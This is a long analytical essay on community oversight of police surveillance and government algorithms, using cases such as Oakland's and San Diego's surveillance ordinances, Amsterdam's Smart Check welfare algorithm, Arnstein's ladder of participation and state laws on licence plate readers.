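Some critics object to auditing certain systems at all. Suppose an auditor finds that a city's face recognition system is equally accurate for every race. The mayor announces that it is fair, the council renews the contract, and people who never wanted the police to scan their faces now have to argue against the audit. Researchers call the misleading use of audits "audit washing". For example, a New York vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". In the public version of that audit, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group or the amount of missing data.

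The critics are right that auditors usually take the system's existence for granted. An auditor who measures error rates can recommend a better model or camera, but she has no way to report that errors are not the main problem. Better auditing could even harm an immigrant who fears a correct match, since it would help the police find her.

But refusing audits would leave the same people with less evidence. The systems are often already running, and people campaigning against them need to know what they do. In Mountain View, evidence of who had searched the camera data led the council to end the contract. Tempe turned off its cameras even though monthly audits had found no misuse, so a clean audit doesn't oblige a city to keep a system. Hartmann and colleagues also point to Rotterdam, where a system for detecting welfare fraud often labelled immigrants as fraudsters. Somebody has to find such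 a pattern before people can campaign against it.

The objection is strongest against audits that produce a certificate and weakest against those that publish counts. A certificate encourages people to stop asking questions, whereas both sides can use a count of how often police searched for cars near a mosque. If the people who commissioned the audit have already ruled out ending the system, critics have good reason not to lend their names to the audit, though they may still want to read the results.

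## Community control and its limits

An auditor can count how often police searched for cars near a mosque, but she doesn't decide whether the cameras stay. Residents who want a say in that decision are usually invited to a meeting, and the meeting's value depends on what they have the power to do there. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme that funded cities to renew poor neighbourhoods and told them to involve residents.

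The table lists her eight rungs from the bottom up, with invented examples about police cameras.

| Rung | What residents can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | Sit on a committee that the police use for publicity |
| 2. Therapy | Adjust | Attend a class on getting over their fear of cameras |
| 3. Informing | Read | Get a leaflet after the city has bought the cameras |
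| 4. Consultation | Speak | Answer a survey or comment at a hearing |
| 5. Placation | Advise | Hold seats on a board whose advice the city can ignore |
| 6. Partnership | Bargain | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Decide, or veto | Hold most seats on the body that approves cameras |
| 8. Citizen control | Run it | Manage the system and hire its staff |

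Arnstein did not count the two lowest rungs as participation. One of them is therapy, and her example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital. She called rungs three to five tokenism, because residents can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic. The officials had already written the proposal, but they called the show of hands participation in planning it.

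Residents gain real power when their participation reaches the level of partnership or higher. In Philadelphia they threatened to protest against the city's Model Cities application and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation, and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council. About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of them angry residents had forced the city to share it.

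Most participation in AI gives people little say in decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes users as informed or consulted at best. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 AI projects that described themselves as participatory. Three involved people throughout. Ten let people help set the system's scope and purpose, while the other 70 let them only suggest improvements.

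### Seeing and stopping

Participation can give a sceptic better evidence. A board member who reads the contract, the search log and the sharing settings can tell her neighbours things they can't see for themselves. Even rung five allows this if the institution hands over the documents.

The power to stop a system can help people who still doubt the promise because, like deleting records quickly, it reduces what they could lose. Suppose a board of residents could switch off the cameras at the first sign of a breach, and that this would prevent half the harm that the neighbour without legal status expects from a broken promise. Her trust threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.82, though she would also have to trust the board.

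A board's approval, like an auditor's, is more credible if the board sometimes refuses. A resident who hears that a privacy board approved the cameras should ask which proposals the board has rejected.

### How a surveillance ordinance works

Since 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has promoted a model law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance, and more than twenty American cities and counties have passed versions of it. *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST* (Martinez, 2024) describes the aim as basic democratic oversight of each police technology, through public disclosure and a council vote.

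Under a law of this kind, a police department that wants drones first has to tell the public, then write an impact report and a use policy. The report explains what the drones do, what they cost and whom they might harm. The policy sets out who may fly them, for what purposes, and how long the department keeps the footage. Residents can comment at a public meeting. A board of residents reviews both documents and advises the city council, which holds a hearing and votes. If the council approves the drones, the department has to report every year on how it used them, and the council can change or withdraw its approval. According to Cities Today, San Diego's police may use unapproved technology in an emergency but have to report it.

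Every step depends on someone who may want the drones. The department writes the impact report and compiles the annual report from its own records. If officials decide that a tool isn't surveillance, the process never starts. Although the campaign has "community control" in its name, these laws put residents on rung five because the council has the final vote.

An ordinance still gives residents more say than they would have without one. Vogel (2026) reports in *The Fight Against Surveillance Cameras Is a Struggle for Democracy* that when residents of Madison County, North Carolina, came to a meeting to talk about the county's AI cameras, a commissioner told them, "You will not speak on Flock tonight."

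### Oakland

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents fought a plan to combine camera feeds and other data from across the city in one surveillance centre. The city passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018 and, with the commission's support, banned its own use of face recognition in 2019 and predictive policing software in 2021. These bans are the clearest cases of a board helping to keep a technology out altogether.

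The commission was less successful with licence plate readers. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million plan to expand the city's Flock network, because members worried about data sharing and the company, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November more than 100 people signed up to speak to the council's public safety committee, the vast majority against the contract. The committee split 2–2, which meant the plan would not go to the full council (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025)). The full council took up the plan anyway and voted on 16 December to expand the network, as Gokhale (2025) reports in *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*.

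The council approved the contract 7–1 after significantly amending it. The commission and the protesters had delayed the purchase by about two months and probably improved its terms. This was a partial success for residents who wanted safer cameras, but for those who wanted none, the city had signed a contract that two separate bodies had failed to approve.

### How San Diego's law shrank

San Diego's ordinance also grew out of a fight over cameras. The city had installed streetlight cameras, partly to study traffic, and residents later learned that the police were using the footage. Thirty local organisations formed a coalition in response, and in 2022 the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance.

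The law covered about 300 items of technology that the city already had and gave departments a year to get them approved. In August 2023 the council extended this to four years. None of the 300 had completed a full review by then, according to StateScoop, and some of the public meetings had drawn few people. The police network of streetlight cameras and plate readers was the first to complete the process. The council approved it, although the board had recommended rejecting the police's plate reader policies, according to DSA San Diego, a socialist group that had campaigned for the ordinance.

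That review took eight months and was still the only one the city had completed when the council next amended the law (The San Diego Union-Tribune, 2024). At that pace, 300 reviews done one at a time would take 200 years. City officials blamed the law's wording. Some advocates blamed the city, which had not produced a definitive list of its technologies and had long left a board seat empty. Both explanations are plausible, and the process could have stalled without bad faith on either side. In *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance*, the board's leaders, Anyanetu and Parsi (2023), welcomed the intention to make the law clearer.

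The amendments also narrowed what the board reviews. The council passed them 6–2 in a first vote in January 2024, over the objections of more than a dozen residents and privacy advocates at the meeting (KPBS, 2024). According to Courthouse News, they exempted security cameras at public facilities, city staff who work on federal task forces, and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use. It makes sense to spare volunteers from reviewing every camera in a library car park, but the other two exemptions cover cooperation between local police and federal agents, which a resident afraid of deportation would most want reviewed.

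In November 2025 the board formally recommended that the city stop using its Flock system. Tamrat reports that police credited plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and leading to more than 420 arrests, and the department kept working with the company. Six months later the board learned from reporters that the department also had a contract for Flock Nova, software that lets police search many data sources together. The board had been "kept in the dark", according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Its chair, Tim Blood, then asked for a formal role in deciding whether a new tool counts as surveillance. Without that role, the board can review only what other officials choose to bring to it.

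### Berkeley reads the contract

In March 2026 Berkeley's police wanted to add fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones to the Flock platform that already ran the city's plate readers. The volunteer board that oversees the department told the city council that the city had reviewed each programme separately but that, to the board's knowledge, nobody had assessed the combination (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council*, 2026). An officer could identify a car by its plate, call up video of the area and send a drone after it, all from one screen. Surveillance ordinances generally leave such combinations unassessed because reviews under them cover one technology at a time.

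The board had received the main contract less than 27 hours before its meeting, and its members found several terms that no police report to the council had disclosed. Flock could upgrade the platform without the city's consent. The board believed the company had switched on wider searches in other cities this way. Flock could also keep anonymised data from the city forever, and its liability was limited to one year's fees, or roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme. The city could leave early only if Flock went out of business or if the city proved a serious breach that the company had failed to fix within 30 days.

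The board asked the council to delay its vote and proposed nine changes to the contract, including a rule that Flock get written consent before changing any feature that affects access to data. It also wanted the police to check the access logs at least once a month and report the results to the board. In a separate letter, it asked the council to limit drones to listed emergencies at first and to ban using them to monitor protests without a warrant.

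The board did well at the kind of participation that supplies facts. Few residents would have read the contract, and the police chief may not have noticed these terms either. The board wasn't simply collecting complaints, since it also admitted that a single supplier would make police work more efficient and credited the contract for stating clearly that the city owns its data. But the council was free to ignore every recommendation.

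### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam consulted the people affected before it tried out Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then dropped the algorithm. About 35,000 residents receive welfare benefits. When an application looks suspicious, investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and in more than half of these investigations they find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and later gave journalists the model and data on its results, which they describe in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

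Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It left out gender and nationality. The city's data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected when city staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021, and staff then removed some variables, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

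The council worried about investigating people who had not committed fraud, and a rough calculation shows why. By its figure, about 30 in 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, or 70 in 1,000. Even if those 70 included every fraudulent applicant, the other 40 would be investigated without having committed fraud, though some might have made honest mistakes on the form.

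The city carried on and tested the model for bias. It compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By this measure the first version was unfair to people without Dutch nationality, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the others, so by that measure it was harder on the Dutch (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can remove every such gap. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The people who bear that burden are at least as qualified as data scientists to choose the measure.

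The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between nationalities nearly closed. In 2023 they ran it on almost 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but led to more of them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

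The city's account, on its research site Openresearch.Amsterdam, says that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing because they published their figures, which the city itself had calculated. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a government page that informs the public about the system, marks it as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, an assurance that the trial had undermined.

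Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the Participation Council's no achieved

The Participation Council's objection led the developers to remove some variables from Smart Check, but the project continued for another 20 months. The Participation Council's warning about discrimination turned out to be right. For much of that time, even the elected city council was only being informed, which is rung three of Arnstein's ladder. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, learned about the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

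Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city had made preventing discrimination a condition and, after measuring the results, could not show that it had met it. He also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. The project's staff had wanted about another year to improve the model, and an official who cared only about finishing would have agreed. Amsterdam's residents therefore have fairly good evidence that the city will drop a system that fails the city's own test, but much weaker evidence that it will drop one because the people affected object.

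Dropping Smart Check did not make the welfare system fair. The city went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often in its own tests. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on the cost of living and the endless paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A veto would not have given them any of this, because it only lets people choose between an official proposal and what they already have.

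Two months after the alderman's decision, the city council abolished the Participation Council. An evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). Its successor, set up a year later, can only advise. The city executive appoints its members, and nobody who sat on the old council may join (City of Amsterdam, *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025). The city says the ban gives new people a turn, a normal reason for term limits. But the ban also shut out every council member who had opposed Smart Check, and a benefit recipient who knew only the order of events could reasonably suspect a connection.

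### The Havasupai and the right to refuse research

The Havasupai Tribe, whose roughly 650 members live in and around the Grand Canyon, had more power than Amsterdam's welfare recipients. In 1990, worried about diabetes, it let researchers from Arizona State University collect blood samples, and more than 200 members gave them over the next few years. The consent form mentioned research into behavioural and medical disorders, but members understood the study to be about diabetes.

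The researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. Members found the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding humiliating. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon, and some feared that it could weaken their claim to the land. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out about the research in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the samples.

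The tribe banished the university's researchers from its reservation and went to court. In 2010 the university's governing board settled the case by paying $700,000 to 41 members, returning the blood and promising other help. Therese Markow, the geneticist who had led the work, maintained that the participants had consented to wider research, and no court ruled on whether they had.

As with the licence plate readers, people agreed to one use of their data and those who held it found others. Some tribes now control in advance how their data is used. The Navajo Nation banned genetic research on its land in 2002, and its own review board must approve any study of its people. Researchers apply to this board as well as to their university's ethics committee, and return to the board before they publish. The Nation keeps ownership of the data. A university committee mainly considers the risks to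 each participant, whereas the tribal board can also consider whether a study would hurt the tribe as a whole, as the migration research might have done.

These rules belong on the top two rungs of the ladder. They give a tribal member good reason to take part in a study the board has approved, because she knows that the board could have refused and that the researchers will need its permission again later. But a ban also binds members who would like to take part, including people with inherited diseases that genetic research might help to treat, and Navajo officials have discussed relaxing their nation's ban.

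Other surveilled communities can copy only part of how tribes control research. Tribes are governments with their own land and laws, so they can keep researchers out. A Muslim neighbourhood in an American city can't ban cameras from a public road. Blood samples are also easier to recover than data, because a company can return a database and keep a secret copy.

### Advisers without power

Companies sometimes appoint outside advisers to show that someone is watching them. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, so the board had some influence.

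In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project.

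The members' resignation got more attention than their vote, but they could resign only once, and doing so left Axon with fewer internal critics. Until then, an outsider would have had trouble telling whether Axon followed the board's advice because it had to or because it happened to agree. Even if a company agrees with its advisers for four years, outsiders learn whether the advice is binding only when the two sides disagree about something the company wants.

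### The case for refusal

Some campaigners think that surveilled communities should not join such boards. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which has organised against police surveillance in Los Angeles since 2011, opposes oversight ordinances as well as the technology they cover. Its members argue that an ordinance shifts the debate from whether the police should watch a neighbourhood to how they should do it. They also argue that a council vote gives public approval to technology the police had been using quietly, and that editing use policies takes up time people might have spent organising their neighbours.

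*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* similarly argues that, for AI in general, participation can co-opt people into accepting a system if they aren't allowed to question whether it should exist. Arnstein wrote that participation without power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". San Diego is a good example for the coalition because the first technology to complete the city's review had failed to persuade the board, yet the police could still truthfully say that it had gone through oversight.

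The coalition can also point to its own results in Los Angeles, which had no ordinance like the ACLU's. In 2019 the city's police ended LASER, a programme that singled out supposed chronic offenders for extra attention. A year later they dropped PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. But the coalition's influence is hard to separate from other causes. LASER ended soon after the police department's inspector general criticised it, and the department said it dropped PredPol to save money during the pandemic.

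Supporters of ordinances reply that refusing to sit on a board doesn't remove any cameras. Without a law requiring police to disclose what they have, campaigners depend on leaks, lawsuits and records requests, as the coalition itself did to learn about LASER. Under an ordinance, police release some of the same documents routinely. Oakland, which has both an ordinance and a commission, has banned two technologies. An advisory board has also been useful to a group that wants refusal. DSA San Diego now cites the board's 2023 advice in its campaign to end plate readers in the city.

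The coalition seems right that most of these boards can't stop anything, and its opponents seem right that the boards uncover things. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a review process makes it easier or harder to get rid of a technology afterwards. Researchers could examine this by comparing how many proposals police forces withdrew, cut back or lost in similar cities with and without ordinances. Officials could remove much of the disagreement by giving boards the power to suspend a system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends enforceable rights of this kind, including "pause triggers", conditions under which a system has to stop.

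### Who speaks for a community

A board with veto power needs a good claim to represent the people it protects. Oakland's commission, chosen by the mayor and city councillors, voted against the Flock contract, but the elected council voted for it 7–1. A councillor could fairly argue that the council has a better mandate, and that residents who want the police to find stolen cars are part of the community too. But surveilled communities are often minorities, and a majority that doesn't fear the cameras can always outvote them.

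Arnstein describes the same dispute in the 1960s. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils already represented the community. Adam Walinsky replied that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a mostly Black part of New York with 450,000 people, got its first member of Congress only in 1968, after a lawsuit. Arnstein also lists arguments against community control, including that it costs more, splits up public services and lets opportunists from minority groups exploit their neighbours as white politicians had done. She took these arguments seriously but pointed out that residents had tried everything else.

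She also did not think that the residents on these boards were typical. A federal study had found that those involved in Model Cities were mostly upwardly mobile working-class people, whose views probably differed from those of the unemployed, the young and the militant. The same problem is likely on a privacy board. Undocumented immigrants have more at stake than almost anyone, but they are unlikely to apply for a seat that requires them to give their names and speak at recorded meetings. A lawyer from an immigrant rights group can speak for them, but may care most about winning a test case, while they want to drive to work without worrying. Choosing members by lot from affected groups, or letting community organisations nominate them, might help, and either would be better than letting the police chief choose.

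Ordinary people can do some of the work of evaluating AI systems without special training. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to evaluate up to three government AI systems each, drawn from 13 scenarios, after showing them how a fictional social worker would do it. Participants rated mistakes as riskiest in a system for detecting immigration fraud (4.33 on a five-point scale) and least risky in one for managing renewable energy (3.20). In 81.5% of their answers they named at least one group that the researchers had also identified as vulnerable, but on average they found only about half of those groups.

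The lay auditors were worst at spotting risks to parents, naming parents in only 29% of the cases where the researchers thought they should. Amsterdam's professionals overlooked parents too. Lay auditors may therefore miss some of the same risks as experts, unless the system affects the auditors themselves.

The study doesn't show how well a surveilled community would audit a system. The researchers recruited online workers and removed anyone who failed questions about a video on AI bias. About five of the 130 people who first responded were immigrants or refugees. The researchers also marked participants against answers they had written themselves. They suggest that taking part might make people trust the system more, but they did not test this.

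### Who does the work

The members of San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board are volunteers. In March 2026 they were reviewing an armoured police vehicle and the fire department's annual surveillance report, and meeting the police about auditing plate readers, according to the board's minutes (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026). They had also produced the *TRUST Ordinance Compliance Guide* (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026), which explains to city departments how to follow the law. A member who spent five hours reading the documents for each of the city's 300 technologies would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

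People with jobs and children can't serve on community boards for long, and the boards are weaker when members leave. Two of the nine seats on Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission were empty in September 2025, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). San Diego's board could continue meeting in the summer of 2024 only because the council made new appointments. A city that dislikes its board can leave seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it.

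The burden of participation falls hardest on people institutions have already treated badly. Residents in Model Cities attended up to five meetings a week. One woman complained to Arnstein's contemporaries that a survey interviewer earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". Members of Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ+ people in the field, make the same complaint about AI. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) write that volunteers do much of the independent monitoring of AI, and that many of the organisations with paid staff get money from the companies they watch. They want developers to pay the people they consult and give them the power to stop a harmful project.

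Paying members or helping them with the work can also compromise their independence, depending on who provides the support. City staff organise the meetings of Amsterdam's new advisory council, explain policy to its members and write up its advice according to the members' wishes. This makes it much easier for a single mother on benefits to serve, but the staff who draft her objections work for the office she is objecting to. Philadelphia's residents avoided that problem by using their monthly grant to hire their own planners.

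## Making promises costly to break

Most boards and auditors can only embarrass a city that breaks a promise, and embarrassment is not enough to deter some cities. Residents have more reason to believe a promise if the city or its supplier would lose something valuable by breaking it.

Political scientists call such a promise a costly signal, because a dishonest party would lose more by making it than it would gain. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea to AI. It deals mainly with governments and companies trying to read each other's intentions, and it groups costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. A government can tie its hands by committing itself in public, so that it loses face if it backs down. It can also accept sunk costs, which it bears at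 the start, or instalment costs, which it bears over time, such as years of inspections. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the government can recover them later, depending on what it does.

A camera supplier could back a promise in four ways. Its chief executive could make the promise on the record at a council meeting, or the company could build an expensive privacy centre, agree to ten years of outside audits, or deposit $5 million with a court and get a tenth back for every year without a breach. The deposit is the best option, because a supplier that plans to cheat expects to lose it. The privacy centre is the worst, because a dishonest supplier would also build one if the contracts were worth enough. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments, and most of them made a signal more credible only when the cost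 was high.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a supplier could earn $10 million by secretly letting other agencies search a city's camera records, and would owe $50 million if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so cheating is profitable on average. At 50%, the expected penalty is $25 million, and cheating loses money on average. A promise separates honest suppliers from dishonest ones only if the chance of discovery times the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating, which in this example requires a chance above 20%.

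Audits raise the chance of catching a broken promise, and laws raise the penalty. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Large fines also have limits, since a supplier with only $30 million can't pay a $50 million fine, and a manager who expects to have left by the time anyone checks may not care about it. But detection is harder to improve. A legislature can double a fine quickly, while doubling the chance of detection takes auditors, logs and access to case files.

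A heavy penalty also makes the promise better evidence of honesty. If the penalty would deter seven in ten dishonest suppliers from making the promise, and every honest one still makes it, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 3.3. The resident who put the chance that her supplier was honest at 0.37 after a betrayal would raise it to 0.66, a slightly larger change than the audit produced in the earlier table. The penalty also gives any dishonest supplier that makes the promise a reason to keep it, so she can rely on the promise without thinking well of the company.

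Honest suppliers make mistakes, and one that fears a $50 million fine for a wrong default setting may refuse to promise anything. If half of the honest suppliers refuse, the ratio drops to 1.7 and the resident's confidence reaches only 0.49. A sensible law would fine a supplier much less for an error it finds and reports quickly than for one it hides.

### State laws on licence plate data

In 2026 several states passed laws limiting license plate readers. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) passed the Senate 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10, and took effect on 30 March. Oregon's governor signed the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1516* (2026) on 31 March. Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October. New Mexico also restricted the sharing of plate data, and at least 16 other states already had laws on plate readers, according to the Albuquerque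 Journal.

Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Washington generally limits storage of plate reader data to 21 days, and that some advocates called the law watered down. Every agency with plate readers has to register them with the state. The form on the Attorney General's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System Registration* page requires the agency head to certify that the system meets the law's requirements. This makes a named person accountable, which should lead police chiefs to ask more questions. But the chief in Mountain View would presumably have signed such a form in good faith while the wrong settings were on.

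Oregon police must delete license plate data after 30 days unless it belongs to an ongoing investigation or court case. Willamette Week's *Flock Congratulates Oregon for Not Restricting Its Operations Too Much* (2026) reported that Flock supported the law. Its support isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an honest company has no reason to fear a penalty for something it doesn't plan to do. But 30 days was also Flock's own standard at the time, so on this point the law required nothing new of the company.

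Oregon lets residents sue suppliers that sell or misuse license plate data. According to *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026), residents must show intent or gross negligence, and one critic objected that this leaves enforcement to individuals who need lawyers. A supplier that accidentally left a sharing setting on would probably not be liable.

Connecticut's law is the most detailed. *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research office, describes a 21-day limit and a ban on using the data for immigration enforcement. Police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island can get data if they promise in writing to respect the bans. Other outside agencies, including federal ones, need a judge's warrant, except for possible matches with the federal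 terrorist watch list. A Connecticut police force that suspects an outside agency of breaking its promise must tell the state's police standards council. If the council agrees, every police force in the state must stop sharing data with that agency.

The law also makes misuse easier to detect. The plate records stay confidential, but the public can request audits and the logs of who used the system, with the plate data blacked out. This keeps neighbours from looking up a driver but still lets a reporter see which agencies have searched the records.

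The penalties are weaker. The attorney general can sue a supplier for damages, which go to the people it harmed, and for fines of up to $2,500 per violation. With a 50% chance of detection, fines alone would outweigh a $10 million gain only if the court found more than 8,000 violations. A judge could reach that number by counting every improper disclosure separately, as the judge in the IRS case did, but one who treated a wrong setting as a single violation would fine the company at most $2,500. Individuals can sue only to stop a practice or have a court declare it illegal, and they may recover legal fees but not damages.

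One protection in the law could deter the people it is meant to protect. Police may not place fixed cameras at or near nonprofits that mainly serve immigrants, or clinics that mainly provide gender-affirming care. To qualify, an organisation has to notify the police standards council of its location. A legal aid group whose clients fear the police might decide not to do so.

### Letting people sue

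Since 2008, Illinois's biometric privacy law has required private companies to get written consent before collecting someone's fingerprints or face scan. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people don't have to prove any further harm, which matters because victims of secret searches can rarely show how they were harmed.

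Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its use of facial recognition on users' photos. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of pictures on the internet, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States and to stop supplying Illinois police for five years. Neither lawsuit needed a state official's approval, so a governor who favoured the companies couldn't have blocked it.

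The size of the penalty alarmed employers that use fingerprint scanners to clock workers in. In 2023 the supreme court held that every scan counts as a violation, and White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each person to one payment per company. That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows that a legislature can lower a penalty once companies face large payments.

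The law also exempts government agencies and contractors working for them. An immigrant in Chicago can sue a supermarket for scanning her face without permission, but she can't use the same law to sue the police or a company that scans faces for them.

### Contracts

A city can write its own penalties into a contract without waiting for the legislature, but Berkeley's contract with Flock instead capped the company's liability at about $80,000 or less for each programme. Flock could therefore profit from cheating whenever it brought in more than the cap, even if every breach were discovered.

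A stronger contract would set the damages in advance, because the harm from a leaked location record is hard to price. It would also let the city cancel immediately after a serious breach, without giving the supplier 30 days to fix it, because the supplier can correct a setting in that time but can't take back records that an outside agency has already copied.

The right to cancel a contract deters the other party only if that party needs the contract. It works better for cities that buy from Flock, which has lost business over privacy, than for OpenAI, whose right to end its Pentagon contract is a threat only if the department would struggle to replace the company.

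The city should also own the search logs and keep its own copy, because a supplier that keeps the only copy can hide an improper search by losing the log. A contract could treat a missing log as a breach, with the same damages as an improper search, so that the supplier would gain nothing by losing one.

Residents, however, aren't parties to the contract, so a driver whose records leaked usually can't sue the supplier, even when the city avoids suing to spare itself embarrassment. Connecticut partly solves this by requiring certain terms in the contract. The supplier must agree not to sell the data, not to let anyone else see it without a warrant or court order, and to accept lawsuits in Connecticut's courts. These terms override the supplier's own terms of service, and the attorney general can sue over breaches even if the city would rather not.

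### Making a search impossible

The safest promise about data is not to collect it, because nobody can search a record that doesn't exist. In 2016 a federal grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Signal could supply only the dates the user had created the account and last connected, because it kept nothing else.

A camera network has to collect data to be useful, but it can delete most of it very quickly. New Hampshire requires its police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a list of wanted vehicles. The shopkeeper in the earlier example could still get his van back under this rule, because a camera would match its plate to the list as it drove past. But detectives couldn't look up which cars were near a murder last Tuesday, and many police chiefs would consider that too great a loss.

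The three-minute rule protects his neighbour without legal status better than a fine would, because it leaves no history of her movements to leak. She would still need to worry about the list of wanted vehicles. Connecticut, for example, lets police compare plates with the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which includes a file on immigration violators. The state's ban on immigration enforcement therefore depends partly on software or officers excluding those matches.

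Deletion also has to cover any information derived from the records. Otherwise, a police department could erase every plate and still keep a list of the cars that come to a mosque each Friday. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) therefore defines plate data to include anything derived or inferred from it. Departments should keep logs of who searched the data much longer than the data itself, because deleting the logs early would destroy evidence of misuse.

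A city could encrypt the records it does keep and hold the only key. The supplier could then no longer open the data to others, as Flock did in Illinois and Mountain View, and outsiders would have to go through the city. But searches across many departments, the feature police like most, would be slower or impossible. Connecticut's legislature took a milder approach, requiring suppliers to store each agency's data separately, but removed the requirement later the same year.

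A company that changes its mind can undo some technical limits with a software update, and residents can't see those limits for themselves. But an auditor can check how a system works more easily than she can judge the motives behind thousands of searches, and a new mayor can't recover data that a previous mayor deleted.

### Four decades of the Handschu rules

A mayor can renegotiate a contract and a legislature can repeal a law, as Congress did with the census promise in 1942. But a court order has bound New York City's police for four decades, and they can't change it without a judge's agreement.

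In 1971 a lawyer named Barbara Handschu and 15 other activists sued the New York police for spying on political groups. A trial of Black Panther Party members had just shown how thoroughly undercover officers had infiltrated the party. Under a 1985 settlement, the police could investigate political activity only if they had specific information about a crime, and only through one section of the department. A panel of two police officials and a civilian chosen by the mayor had to approve the investigations.

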